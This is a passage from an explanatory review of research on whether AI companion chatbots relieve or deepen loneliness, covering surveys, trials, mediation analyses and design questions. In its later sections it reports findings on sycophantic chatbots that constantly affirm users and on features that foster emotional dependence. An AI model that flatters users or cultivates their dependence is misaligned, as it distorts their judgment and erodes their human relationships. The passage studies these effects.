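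Under other theories, higher self-esteem could itself reduce loneliness. Leary mentions one in which self-esteem reflects how well people cope with difficulties, and higher self-esteem helps them cope better in future. A shy man whose companion helped him feel more capable might talk to his colleagues and become less lonely. This would take days or weeks, though, so it couldn't explain why people feel less lonely fifteen minutes into a chat.

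There is some evidence that people can feel better about themselves while becoming less connected to others. In the study by Gupta, Saxena and Kataria that Petrova describes, emotionally intelligent chatbots could improve psychological well-being, which includes self-esteem, but damage social well-being, which covers face-to-face relationships. However, self-esteem is only one part of psychological well-being, and someone who is neglecting her friends may still feel accepted by her chatbot. According to PsyPost's *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties*, the researchers asked the experiment's 167 students to imagine feeling lonely and needing to chat with a digital friend, so they didn't test people who were actually lonely.

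It is also unclear how much a chatbot's acceptance affects self-esteem. The thesis *An Evolutionary-Psychological Interpretation of Self-Esteem* repeated two of Leary's studies with extra conditions and found that the effect of exclusion on self-esteem depended partly on who did the rejecting. The effect of acceptance probably also depends on who does the accepting. A user who knows that her companion would accept anyone has little reason to take its approval as a sign of her own worth. Being non-judgmental, one of the three qualities in synthetic mindfulness, might therefore make a companion comforting to talk to but weaken its effect on self-esteem.

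### Where belonging and loneliness overlap

Measures of belonging and loneliness partly overlap. According to EBSCO's reference entry on belonging, it seems to depend on the perceived quality of relationships rather than their number, which is largely true of loneliness too. One of the three questions in the short UCLA loneliness scale is about feeling left out, and someone who feels left out is unlikely to feel fully accepted.

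Loneliness only partly overlaps with a lack of belonging or self-esteem. A widower may feel valued by his family and his choir but still be lonely without his wife, and someone who belongs to no particular group may not mind.

Even a partial overlap between the belonging and loneliness questionnaires can make belonging look like a cause of relief when it isn't. A chat might lower loneliness by 8 points purely by distracting people. If 80% of the variation in belonging scores reflected loneliness in reverse and the other 20% were random error, a standard analysis would attribute 6.4 of those points (8 × 0.8) to belonging, although belonging had no effect. The Durham team could have reduced this problem by checking that participants' answers distinguished the two feelings, for example by testing whether answers to the belonging questions correlated more strongly with one another than with answers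 to the loneliness questions.

### Close to an AI, but no less lonely

Many users feel that an AI meets some of their need for connection, but this seems to have little to do with how lonely they are. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who used AI for social purposes. About three quarters had chosen a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT as their companion, and about a fifth used a dedicated companion app.

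The researchers divided participants into five groups by how they related to the AI, from people who treated it as an object to people who felt closely bonded with it. They compared the groups on loneliness over the past two weeks and on "relatedness", meaning how much interacting with the AI made people feel close to others and cared for. Both scores run from 1 to 7.

| Relationship with the AI | Share of users | Relatedness | Loneliness |
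|---|---|---|---|
| Treated as an object | 8.3% | 2.67 | 4.05 |
| Useful but distant | 27.2% | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Neutral | 22.2% | 4.29 | 3.92 |
| Casually intimate | 35.9% | 5.10 | 3.39 |
| Closely bonded | 6.5% | 6.00 | 2.63 |

Group differences accounted for 34% of the variation in relatedness but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. This contrast is partly due to the method. Sahandi and Banks grouped participants using ratings of closeness and bonding with the AI, so the groups were bound to differ in how close the AI made people feel.

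The two largest groups were equally lonely, even though casually intimate users scored 2 points higher on relatedness than users who found the AI useful but kept their distance. If feeling close to an AI relieves loneliness, the intimate users should have been less lonely, unless they started out lonelier and the AI brought them down to the same level. The survey took place only once, so it can't rule that out.

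The closely bonded users were the least lonely, which fits the Durham explanation better. But there were only about 30 of them, and chance could explain the gap between them and either of the two largest groups. People with satisfying social lives may also bond more easily with anything, including a chatbot.

These results suggest that belonging with an AI differs from belonging in general. A user can feel that her companion accepts her and still feel left out at work. The ResponseSource release says the AI strengthens users' "sense of belonging" but doesn't specify which kind the team measured. If the team asked about belonging with the companion, its questions would overlap less with loneliness, but it would also be harder to assume that this kind of belonging is linked to loneliness.

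Sahandi and Banks also found that, on average, no group rated the AI's capacity to have feelings above the middle of the scale. Even the closely bonded users averaged 3.94 out of 7. Users can apparently feel cared for by something they doubt can care, so a sense of relatedness doesn't seem to require the mutual concern in Baumeister and Leary's theory. This doesn't establish whether that sense lasts or satisfies people as fully as mutual concern does.

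The results might differ among people who use dedicated companion apps. De Freitas describes surveys in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below all their human relationships. In the six-week wellness app trial he cites, students became less lonely and felt more connected to their university, as the Durham explanation predicts, but that doesn't show that one change caused the other.

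### Feeling heard in De Freitas and colleagues' Study 5

Feeling heard is the perception that one's words are received with attention, empathy and respect. There was good reason to expect it to affect loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues cite research in which people who talked about being rejected felt less lonely if they felt listened to. They also describe a four-week programme that reduced loneliness by having trained callers phone people two to five times a week for about ten minutes and listen with empathy.

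In Study 5, participants rated how heard they felt after chatting with a companion, a neutral assistant or a limited bot. They rated three statements, such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes", from 0 to 100. Five more statements covered the chatbot's performance, such as whether it kept track of the context. Because feeling heard is so similar to synthetic mindfulness, the study tests the start of the Durham chain, but it didn't measure belonging or self-esteem.

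| Average | Companion | Assistant | Limited bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in loneliness | 8.73 | 2.10 | −0.51 |
| Feeling heard | 70.63 | 24.85 | 11.51 |
| Performance | 82.25 | 68.92 | 51.17 |

The companion reduced loneliness by 6.63 points more than the assistant (8.73 − 2.10). A mediation analysis estimates how much of such a difference runs through an intermediate variable, here feeling heard:

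total effect = direct effect + (a × b)

The total effect is the 6.63 points. The letter a stands for how much more heard people felt with the companion than with the assistant, 45.78 points (70.63 − 24.85). The letter b stands for how much extra relief goes with each extra point of feeling heard, among people who used the same chatbot and rated its performance equally. It is about 0.133, so someone who felt 10 points more heard tended to get about 1.3 points more relief. Multiplying a by b gives 6.08 points (margin of error 3.72 to 8.51), or 92% of the total. The direct effect is what remains of the total after subtracting the part that runs through feeling heard and any other variable in the analysis.

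#### A likely error in the performance figures

De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether performance explained some of the relief. According to the text of the working paper, it accounted for 1.16 points of the companion's advantage over the limited bot and 2.70 points of its advantage over the assistant. These figures appear to be swapped.

The analysis uses the same value of b for performance in every chatbot comparison. The companion scored 13.33 points higher on performance than the assistant and 31.08 points higher than the limited bot. If 1.16 belongs to the assistant and 2.70 to the limited bot, b is 0.087 in both cases (1.16 ÷ 13.33 and 2.70 ÷ 31.08). In the printed order, b would have two different values, 0.203 for the assistant and 0.037 for the limited bot.

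With the figures corrected, the companion's advantage over the assistant breaks down as follows:

6.63 = 6.08 (feeling heard) + 1.16 (performance) − 0.61 (direct effect)

The negative direct effect, 0.61 of a point, is much smaller than the margin of error, so the simplest reading is that feeling heard and performance account for the companion's whole advantage over the assistant. Taken literally, the effect means that the companion would have relieved loneliness slightly less than the assistant if it had performed no better and made people feel no more heard. The error doesn't change De Freitas and colleagues' conclusion that feeling heard matters more than performance, but it makes the difference larger, at least in the comparison with the assistant.

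### What random assignment leaves open

De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned people to chatbots, so the companion caused people to rate feeling heard 45.78 points higher. But the researchers did not randomly assign how heard each person felt, so the estimate of b is a correlation. It compares people who felt more heard with people who felt less heard by the same chatbot, and those people may differ in many other ways.

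#### The same numbers from a different cause

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A hundred people use a companion and a hundred use an assistant. The companion tells better jokes, so 60 of its users enjoy the chat, and only 20 of the assistant's do. Enjoying the chat lowers a person's loneliness by 15 points, and the other users get no relief. Those who enjoy it also give the chatbot a generous rating of 70 for making them feel heard, while the rest give it 20. Feeling heard has no effect on loneliness.

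- Average relief is 9 points with the companion and 3 with the assistant, so the total effect is 6.
- The average rating for feeling heard is 50 with the companion and 30 with the assistant, so a is 20.
- With either chatbot, people who rated it 50 points higher got 15 points more relief, so b is 15 ÷ 50 = 0.3.

Multiplying a by b gives 6 points, so the analysis would attribute all of the relief to feeling heard, when the jokes were responsible.

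The order could also be reversed. Something else about the chat could have made people less lonely, and they could then have judged the chatbot more kindly because they felt better. The figures would be the same either way. This is possible in Study 5 because participants rated their loneliness and how heard they felt in the same sitting, after the chat.

#### Possible shared causes in Study 5

Some people may see almost any chatbot as attentive. Hwang and colleagues had 110 people who already had AI companions talk to a plain chatbot once a week for four weeks. Participants' views of their own companions strongly predicted how they saw the new chatbot, and by the third week the two views were converging. How attentive a chatbot seems therefore depends partly on the user. If people who tend to see chatbots as attentive also take comfort from a conversation more easily, b would be too large.

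How lonely people were at the start could have a similar effect. Someone who begins at 70 out of 100 has more room to improve than someone who begins at 10, and may also be more eager for a listener.

The performance ratings suggest that general liking affected people's answers. All three chatbots ran on the same model with different instructions, yet participants rated the companion 13 points higher than the assistant on performance. The companion may have shown more clearly that it was following the conversation, but participants may also have rated a friendly chatbot higher on everything. De Freitas and colleagues adjusted for performance when they estimated b, which should remove some of this bias, but probably not all.

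The gap in feeling heard between the companion and the assistant is so wide that even a modest error in b would matter. If half of b came from a shared cause, the relief explained by feeling heard would fall from 6.08 points to 3.04, or 46% of the total. Feeling heard would still be important, but it would no longer explain nearly all of the relief.

In the journal version of their paper, De Freitas and colleagues find that neither self-disclosure nor distraction is enough to explain the relief. Feeling heard could be the cause, but so could enjoyment or a friendly tone.

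The same difficulty affects research on chatbots for mental health. The University of Sussex's *AI therapy works best when you feel emotionally close to your chatbot* reports that therapy was more successful when users felt emotionally close to the chatbot, based on feedback from 4,000 users of a mental health app. The closeness may have helped users open up, as the researchers believe, but users who were already getting better may have grown fond of the app because they credited it with their recovery.

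### Experiments that could test the explanation

To test whether perceived attention relieves loneliness, researchers could give people one of two companions that differed only in how attentive they were. One would respond to details in the user's messages, while the other would reply in general terms. Both would be equally friendly, with similar jokes and replies of the same length. A third group would spend the same amount of time on another enjoyable activity. Participants would also rate their enjoyment, and if the attentive companion was more fun, the researchers would need to adjust it and try again.

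In a trial that came close to this, Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some chatbots a memory. They found no social benefit after a month, which is evidence against a lasting effect from this kind of attentiveness but doesn't rule out relief during or just after a chat.

Testing belonging and self-esteem separately is harder. One approach would be to assign people at random to four groups:

| | No puzzle result | Good puzzle result, seen only by the participant |
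|---|---|---|
| Neutral companion | Comparison group | Self-esteem |
| Welcoming companion | Belonging | Both |

The welcoming companion would treat the user as someone who belongs, for example by greeting her warmly and returning to a joke they had shared, but would never praise her. The puzzle would be easy enough for most people to do well. Nobody else would see the score, so a good result shouldn't make anyone feel more accepted. With about 800 people in total, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2 from either the welcome or the puzzle result.

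If Bahar and colleagues are right about two pathways, the welcome and the private success should each relieve loneliness, and the group that got both should benefit most. If Leary is right, the welcome should relieve loneliness and raise self-esteem, while the private success should do little for loneliness. The private success might not raise self-esteem much either, since Leary's theory predicts that private events have less effect. In that case, the experiment couldn't show how higher self-esteem affects loneliness, but the small effect on self-esteem would support his theory.

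Asking about belonging and self-esteem halfway through the chat, and about loneliness at the end, would also make relief less likely to influence the earlier answers. A direct question about how lonely people feel right now would overlap less with belonging than a question about feeling left out. Repeating that question the next day would show whether a stronger sense of belonging makes the relief last longer than it did in De Freitas and colleagues' week-long experiment.

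## Do companions take the place of people?

A woman who chats with a companion for half an hour after dinner might otherwise have spent that time alone, or she might have phoned her brother. In the second case, time with an AI has replaced time with a person, which researchers call displacement. If displacement is common, companions could relieve loneliness each evening and still deepen it over the years. The Durham team raised a similar concern when they warned that some users may come to prefer companions to people.

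Some evidence suggests that AI use displaces contact with people, but little of it comes from companion apps. Character.AI users who are more engaged with their chatbots spend slightly less time with other people, although it is unclear which came first. In two randomised trials, people who used AI more had less contact with others, but neither trial tested a companion app.

### Empty hours, confidence or lost contact

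If people turn to companions mainly when nobody else is around, their social lives should change little. Many users spend too little time on the apps to cut into their time with friends. MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* reports that 42% of the regular companion users surveyed by Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes logged on a few times a week, and only 15% did so every day. More than 90% said their sessions lasted less than an hour.

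Companions might lead to more human contact. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) suggest in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, the plan for their French trial, that conversations with an AI could help people handle their emotions and so strengthen their relationships. Shy people might also gain confidence. ICT&Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* describes a South Korean study in which students' social anxiety fell by 18% after they talked to a social chatbot several times a week for four weeks. Less anxious students should find it easier to accept invitations, but the drop in anxiety doesn't show whether they went out more.

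Companions could displace people by taking up users' time or by reducing their motivation to socialize. The effect on time is simpler, since an hour spent with a companion can't be spent with a friend. The effect on motivation could matter more, because even a short chat might satisfy the wish to talk to someone. Friends may also come to seem like hard work next to a chatbot that is always available and never needs support in return. Fréget and colleagues add that an AI may take the user's side in a quarrel, which could make reconciliation less likely.

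### A year on Character.AI

Yutong Zhang's team surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI for *Living with AI Companions*, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Both surveys covered how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much they disclosed. In the second, participants also reported how much time a day they had spent with other people in person over the past week, on a six-step scale from less than 10 minutes to more than 3 hours.

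| Engagement with chatbots at the second survey | Link with in-person time | Link with well-being through in-person time | Remaining link with well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship use | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

These figures are standardised coefficients, so they are measured in standard deviations. People whose intensity of use was one standard deviation above average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. If answers about time with people varied as much as answers about time with chatbots, that is about a quarter of a step on the scale. For someone who sees people for around two hours a day, it would be roughly 15 minutes a day.

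The link with well-being is much smaller. People who spent more time with others had higher well-being, with a coefficient of 0.14, so the part of the link that runs through in-person time is −0.17 × 0.14, or about −0.02. That is a tenth of the size researchers conventionally call small. Loneliness was only a small part of the well-being score, as in the team's earlier survey.

The researchers write in their abstract that the links between engagement and well-being were "mainly explained by lower in-person social interaction", but their coefficients suggest a smaller role. In-person time accounted for less than a third of the link for each kind of engagement. The researchers may have written "mainly" because the remaining link was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for in-person time. But for intensity of use, the adjustment only moved the coefficient from −0.08 to −0.06.

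#### Which came first

The surveys were a year apart, but the researchers measured later engagement, in-person time and well-being together in the second one. They had no record of how much time participants had spent with people a year earlier. A close friend moving away during the year could therefore explain both heavier chatbot use and less time with people. Folk and Dunn's surveys have the same problem.

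Use at the first survey is better evidence about the order of events because it came first. It had no significant direct link with well-being a year later, once the researchers adjusted for earlier well-being and later use (−0.03, with a margin of error from −0.13 to 0.06). They also estimated people's use between the two surveys. The more weight these estimates gave to use at the start of the year, the weaker their link with later well-being. This could mean that recent use does harm, or that people use chatbots more when they are already having a bad month.

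#### The people who didn't return

Almost 63% of the original participants didn't take the second survey, mainly because about 60% of the original group were no longer active on Prolific, the recruitment site, and the researchers couldn't contact them. About nine in ten of those still active took part.

The people who returned still differed from those who didn't. They had used the chatbots less intensively at the start, had lower well-being, and were more often single (52%, compared with 41% of the original group). The researchers adjusted for these differences but couldn't adjust for any they hadn't measured. Intensive users, who might be expected to show the most displacement, were the least likely to return.

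#### The other side of a lost conversation

A survey of users can't measure all the harm done when companions take the place of people. If a woman stops ringing her brother, he loses a conversation too. Zhang's team call this a move from "bowling alone" to "chatting alone", after *Bowling Alone*, Robert Putnam's book on the decline of American community life. Telephones and social media connect users with other people, whereas no other person receives the attention a user gives a companion. If many people made this change, even those who never used a companion might have fewer people to talk to.

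### Dinners alone in the French trial

Random assignment avoids the problem of which came first. In their French trial, Fréget and colleagues asked participants how many lunches and dinners they ate alone in the past week, and how often they met friends or relatives from outside the household. People assigned to have daily personal conversations with an AI ate more dinners alone than the control group. Osmonbekov reports that they also spent less time with friends and family in person. Before the trial, the researchers had given reasons why the conversations might strengthen or weaken relationships, and the results favour the view that they weaken them.

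Lost time is an unlikely explanation, because the trial required only one brief conversation a day. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations prolong brooding or reinforce grievances, leaving people slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody. If so, the cause may have been the daily task of discussing personal matters rather than the AI. A control group that wrote about the same subjects in a diary would have helped to distinguish these two possible causes.

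The effect may also be small. Fréget and colleagues calculated that a trial with 8,000 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. With more than 12,000 participants, a statistically significant rise in dinners eaten alone could mean that only a few people in every hundred ate dinner alone one more time that week.

### Losing interest in other people

Gupta, Saxena and Kataria examined motivation more directly in a study in *Psychology & Marketing*. They began by reading what Replika users wrote on Reddit, YouTube and Trustpilot. One user was "hardly left with any time" for friends (Petrova, 2026, *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*). Others neglected their friends because they preferred the chatbot's easy attention, according to PsyPost.

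Their first experiment used written scenarios in which a chatbot replied either with empathy and emotional language or more generically. Students who read about the empathic chatbot expected better mental health but weaker ties with people offline. Both expectations were linked to how close they felt to the chatbot. In a second experiment with 350 students, some imagined using a phone camera that added an image of the chatbot to their room, sitting beside them. These students felt closer to the chatbot and expected a larger benefit to their mental health, but also a greater weakening of their offline ties.

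These results are all predictions about imagined chats. In De Freitas and colleagues' Study 3, people who were about to talk to a chatbot for fifteen minutes expected to feel considerably worse than they actually felt afterwards. Predictions about what a chatbot would do to a friendship are unlikely to be more accurate. The experiments show that students think a sympathetic chatbot would draw them away from other people. The online comments suggest that this has happened to some Replika users, but don't show how many.

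Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied real conversations with chatbots that frequently affirmed users' views. After three weeks, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from such a chatbot as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions. When participants could choose between response styles, most chose the affirming one because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice was better.

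Feeling understood is much like feeling heard, which De Freitas and colleagues think is the main reason companions relieve loneliness. The quality that makes a chat comforting may therefore also make friends seem disappointing. But people can keep seeing their friends even if they enjoy it less. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, people who used Replika reported a stronger wish for company than people who played word games, at least for the first two weeks. We would expect a weaker wish if Replika had reduced their motivation to socialize.

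### Two weeks without AI assistants

If AI takes the place of people, users who give it up should have more human contact. In an experiment from May to July 2026, a team led by Dora Zhao that included Kraut and Yang randomly assigned 625 Americans to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. All had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages, including any sent from their phones.

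| Outcome | Effect of the longer break, in standard deviations | p |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | 0.02 |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Number of social interactions a day | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 | 0.08 |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | 0.58 |

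The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the break had no effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the longer break produced a statistically significant reduction in loneliness, but the reduction was only half the size of what is conventionally called a small effect. The break had no statistically significant effect on mood or general well-being.

The abstract also describes a significant increase in time spent socialising. The average increase wasn't significant, but the gap between the groups grew significantly over the two weeks, perhaps because people need time to make plans.

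People who gave up AI neither worked longer hours nor socialised less, which suggests that AI had not been saving them time that they then spent with friends. When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 42% of the answers described little or no change. Another 9% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions because people were on their devices less, and 8% mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking a relative for a recipe.

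People who had been using ChatGPT for longer benefited more from the break. The amount of time they spent on it each day made no difference, which suggests that lost time was not the main problem. Long-standing users may have got out of the habit of asking other people.

#### Compliance, dropout and a change of analysis

Among people who took the survey at the end of the two weeks, 81% of the long-break group had fully kept to the break, compared with 92% of the one-day group. These lapses probably made the measured effect smaller than the effect of a complete break.

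Uneven dropout could have biased the result in either direction. In the long-break group, 14% missed that survey, compared with 26% of the one-day group, perhaps because the long-break group was offered an $80 bonus for completing the break and the one-day group less than $6. If the people who dropped out of the one-day group were becoming less lonely, the longer break would look more helpful than it was.

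The researchers also departed from their preregistration, a public record of the planned analysis that makes it harder to choose a flattering method afterwards. They had planned to compare loneliness at the start and end of the study, but their main analysis used all five surveys and adjusted for participants' demographics. They disclosed both changes, and an analysis closer to the original plan found a similar effect. Still, with a p-value of 0.03, a modest change of method could determine whether the result counts as significant.

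A larger limit is that the participants rarely used AI for company. A fifth had never used it socially, and only 3% of the topics in their conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe may miss out on a chat with her mother, while someone who tells a companion about her day may miss out on a more intimate conversation or may have nobody else to tell. Giving up a companion could therefore have a larger effect than the one in this experiment, or the opposite effect.

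### A break from companion apps

To find out, researchers could randomly assign people who have used a companion for at least six months to stop using it for either two months or one day. They would record everyone's in-person contact beforehand, which Zhang's team could not do, and then ask about contact and loneliness every week.

| What the companion had been doing | Time with people by the end of the break | Loneliness by the end of the break |
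|---|---|---|
| Filling empty hours | Unchanged | Unchanged or higher |
| Building confidence | Unchanged or lower | Unchanged or higher |
| Displacing people | Higher | Lower |

Having users take a break from a companion would be a good way to test whether it displaces human contact, but not whether it builds social confidence, because that confidence might last through the break. To test for confidence, researchers would do better to give a companion to shy people who had never used one and count how often they met others.

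The first weeks of the break could be misleading, because users may grieve for the companion. When the companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023, users held digital funerals, according to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026). Some Character.AI users described its ban on open-ended chat for under-18s as "absolute hell". *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites research in which Replika users mourned and their mental health worsened after the company removed erotic role-play, although they could still talk to their companions. An early rise in loneliness might therefore reflect grief, even if the user would have been better off without the companion a few months later.

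Researchers could reduce this problem by warning participants well in advance and promising to return the companion unchanged. *Disrupted Companionship* also cites a study in which warning users before an AI interaction ended reduced their feelings of loss, particularly among the most attached. But the most attached users, for whom the answer matters most, might refuse to take part.

A third group could give up another solitary pastime, such as streaming television, for the same amount of time. If this group also became less lonely and saw more of their friends, the benefit would come from having free evenings, not from losing a companion in particular. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations from a simple comparison of final scores, the experiment would need almost 1,600 people in each group, about five times as many as in the ChatGPT experiment.

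Character.AI's ban also allows a comparison that doesn't depend on volunteers. Users just under 18 and just over 18 are alike in most ways, but only the younger ones lost open-ended chat. If companions displace people, the younger users should have seen more of their friends once the initial distress passed. Some of them will have lied about their age or moved to another app, which would make any difference harder to detect.

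## Who benefits, and how design changes the result

Researchers have studied first-year students, paid volunteers, long-standing Character.AI users and people who mostly use ChatGPT for work. The chatbots in these studies ranged from a purpose-built caring companion to whatever AI tool a participant liked. These differences may explain some of the disagreement about loneliness. If a companion helps some people and harms others, a small average effect could hide both.

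### A newcomer and a man isolated for years

Maria and Tom are two hypothetical people who open a companion app. Maria moved to a new city a month ago and knows nobody there, but she has close friends in her old one, so her loneliness is state loneliness. Tom has lived at the same address for ten years and has had no close friend for most of that time, so his is chronic. The three views lead to different predictions for them.

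| View | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Companions relieve loneliness | Less lonely after each chat while she makes new friends | Less lonely after each chat for as long as he uses the app |
| Companions bring no lasting benefit | Recovers as she meets people, about as fast as without the app | About as lonely in a year as he is now |
| Continued use deepens loneliness | Makes friends more slowly and calls her old ones less | Stops looking for company and grows lonelier |

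Maria will probably be less lonely in a year whether or not the app helps, so her recovery would be weak evidence that it works. A lasting improvement in Tom would be stronger evidence, because his loneliness is less likely to fade by itself.

Researchers disagree about whether Maria or Tom has more to gain. Bahar thinks companions may be particularly useful to people like Maria. Dunn, who is more sceptical of chatbots, thinks they might be more valuable to someone like Tom, who has no better company to give up. Maria may also be at greater risk of letting the app replace human contact, because she still has phone calls with old friends and is at the stage when she would normally be making new ones. Tom has little human contact left to replace, so the app would harm him mainly by making him less likely to seek any.

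The trial with Sam, the chatbot that did no better than a diary, is the best evidence about Maria, since its participants had just started university. There is less evidence about Tom. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) cites research in which companions reduced perceived isolation most among people with few social contacts or high social anxiety. But that research involved existing Replika users, and people who found the app useless had probably already stopped using it.

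Even if Tom felt less lonely, he would still be isolated. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that companions offer older people only an illusion of social connection, according to Monash University's *AI imaginary friends no substitute for human connection*. His objection would still apply if their loneliness scores fell.

### The argument that companions widen inequality

In "How AI companions could deepen social inequality" (*Nature Human Behaviour*, September 2026), Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan argue that AI companions may help well-connected people and leave isolated people most exposed to harm. This account relies on SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), a blog post that quotes the paper's press release.

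They argue that people with strong relationships tend to use a companion as a supplement. Maria might use the app to rehearse a difficult conversation before having it with a friend, or to calm down until the friend is free. People without such relationships are more likely to use one as a substitute. They get less practice with other people and may gradually lose social skills, which the team calls "social deskilling".

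The paper offers a framework based on existing research, without new data. Its starting point has some support. In Yutong Zhang's Character.AI survey, people with small social networks were more likely to use chatbots for companionship. But *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) cites other research that found little or no direct link between a lack of social connection and companion use. The framework's later steps, that substitution harms people and erodes their skills, depend on the same disputed evidence as the rest of the debate.

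#### The internet precedent

The team calls the pattern "rich get richer", a phrase Robert Kraut and his colleagues used about the internet in 2002. In one of their samples, internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less. Kraut's team had earlier found small increases in loneliness and depression among new internet users, but these had mostly disappeared when the team followed up with the same households.

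This is a limited precedent for companions. Extraverts in the 1990s may have benefited from the internet because they could use it to find and keep in touch with other people, but a companion gives them nobody else to meet. The first users' loneliness also faded, so early results for companions may not last either.

#### Two ways for the gap to grow

Companions could widen the loneliness gap between isolated and well-connected people even if they affected everyone who relied on them equally. Suppose that using a companion in place of people adds 2 points to a person's loneliness score, and that 30% of isolated people and 10% of well-connected people do this. Average loneliness then rises by 0.6 points among the isolated and 0.2 among the well-connected, so the gap grows by 0.4 points. But if relying on a companion lowers loneliness by 2 points, the gap shrinks by 0.4 points. The effect on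 inequality therefore depends on whether companions help or harm the people who rely on them.

The gap could also grow if the same use harmed isolated people more than others. The evidence on this is mixed. Yutong Zhang and colleagues conclude that the link between AI companionship and well-being depends on how people use chatbots and on their offline social lives, which is consistent with this possibility. But they found no clear difference between people with small and large social networks in how companionship use itself was linked to well-being, and a single survey can't show that companions cause isolated people more harm.

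Other researchers think the benefits and the harms both fall mainly on vulnerable people. AIBM's *Synthetic companions, real risks* calls this a "vulnerability paradox", and *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes a similar "dual effect" on people with few social ties or mental health problems. If companions mostly harm people like Tom, a policy that discouraged him from using one would protect him. If they also help him more than they help others, the same policy would deprive him of that help.

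SmarterArticles reports that, in a survey of 1,006 students who had used Replika for at least a month, 90% were lonely and 30 said without prompting that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show that Replika was responsible. But if even a few of the 30 were right, Replika helped some very vulnerable users in a way that loneliness scores would not capture.

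#### Trials large enough to compare people

A trial could test whether companions affect isolated people differently, but it would need to be large. A trial needs about 790 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of d = 0.2. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 between the effect on isolated people and the effect on everyone else, it needs about 3,100 people if half of them are isolated, and nearly 5,000 if only a fifth are. Most trials of chatbots and loneliness have been much smaller. The French trial, with more than 12,000 participants, should be large enough to compare people who often saw friends at the start with those who did not.

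### Closeness to an AI and loneliness

In Sahandi and Banks's November 2026 analysis, users who had bonded closely with the AI were the least lonely of the five groups, and those who treated it as an object were the loneliest. One might have expected the closely bonded users to be the loneliest if the loneliest people depend on AI the most.

Sahandi and Banks compared every pair of groups and found that only three of the ten differences were statistically significant. Closely bonded users were less lonely than neutral users and than those who treated the AI as an object, and both differences would remain significant after a strict correction for ten comparisons. The third difference, between casually intimate and neutral users, would not. Time spent with the AI, which averaged 5.5 hours a week, was not significantly related to loneliness.

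These results don't refute the inequality argument, because the researchers grouped people by how they related to the AI, not by how many friends they had. The closely bonded users may have had full social lives to begin with. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* suggests this may be because people who feel secure in their relationships spend less effort on fear and defensiveness and can more easily take on new ones. The survey can't show whether this is the reason, or whether bonding with an AI made some lonely people less lonely.

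### Memory and warmth

Liu, Lo and colleagues (2025), who modelled how long-term users' attachment relates to their social lives, recommend giving companions better memory of context to promote healthier outcomes. But a commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026) warns that a system which remembers a user's history and preferences will deepen emotional dependence. In Kirk's randomised trial, which is stronger evidence than either, memory made no difference to people's social health after a month. Memory might still matter over a longer period, since someone who has confided in an app for two years may be reluctant to start again with another.

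Warmth also made almost no difference to social health in that trial, although it made people more interested in using AI for companionship. Maurich Novelli and colleagues argue that features that suggest warmth and personality encourage people to attribute human qualities to a chatbot, and so to rely on it.

People may feel close to a companion even if it doesn't claim to have feelings. Even Sahandi and Banks's closely bonded users were, on average, unsure that the AI could feel anything. The researchers therefore advise designers to avoid deceptive human-like emotions and to work on conversational flow and reliable responses. A companion that followed this advice wouldn't tell a user that it had missed her, but it could still ask how things went with her sister, which fits the Durham team's emphasis on attention. Sahandi and Banks didn't test whether users would feel as close to such a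 companion.

The same survey suggests that usefulness and intimacy go together. Closely bonded users were also the most motivated by practical benefits, averaging 6.95 out of 7. Rules or designs that treat companions and assistants as entirely separate products could therefore miss many close relationships, especially since most participants had chosen a general-purpose assistant.

### Prompts towards human contact

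Designers could also have a companion encourage users to see other people. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) describes companions as "training wheels" for social interaction and mentions a Stanford study in which autistic adults practised conversations with a specialised chatbot. Such practice does not guarantee a better outcome. *Disrupted Companionship* describes research in which companion users valued the chance to rehearse social situations, but their Reddit posts showed increases in several kinds of distress.

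The right prompt would differ for Maria and Tom. If Maria says she has had a bad day, the companion could ask whether she has told her best friend. The same question might only remind Tom that he has nobody to tell. He would need more specific help, such as finding a local chess club and practising what to say when he arrives.

The timing of a prompt may matter too. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, the stronger wish for company among Replika users had disappeared by the third week. A prompt might work best before then, while users still want more company. Researchers could test prompts by giving everyone the same companion, adding prompts for a random half, and counting how often participants met or called other people over the next few months.

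A company could go further and introduce lonely users to one another. Texting a stranger did help the students in Li's trial. But a user who makes friends this way may no longer need the app.

### Features that prolong use and the business case for them

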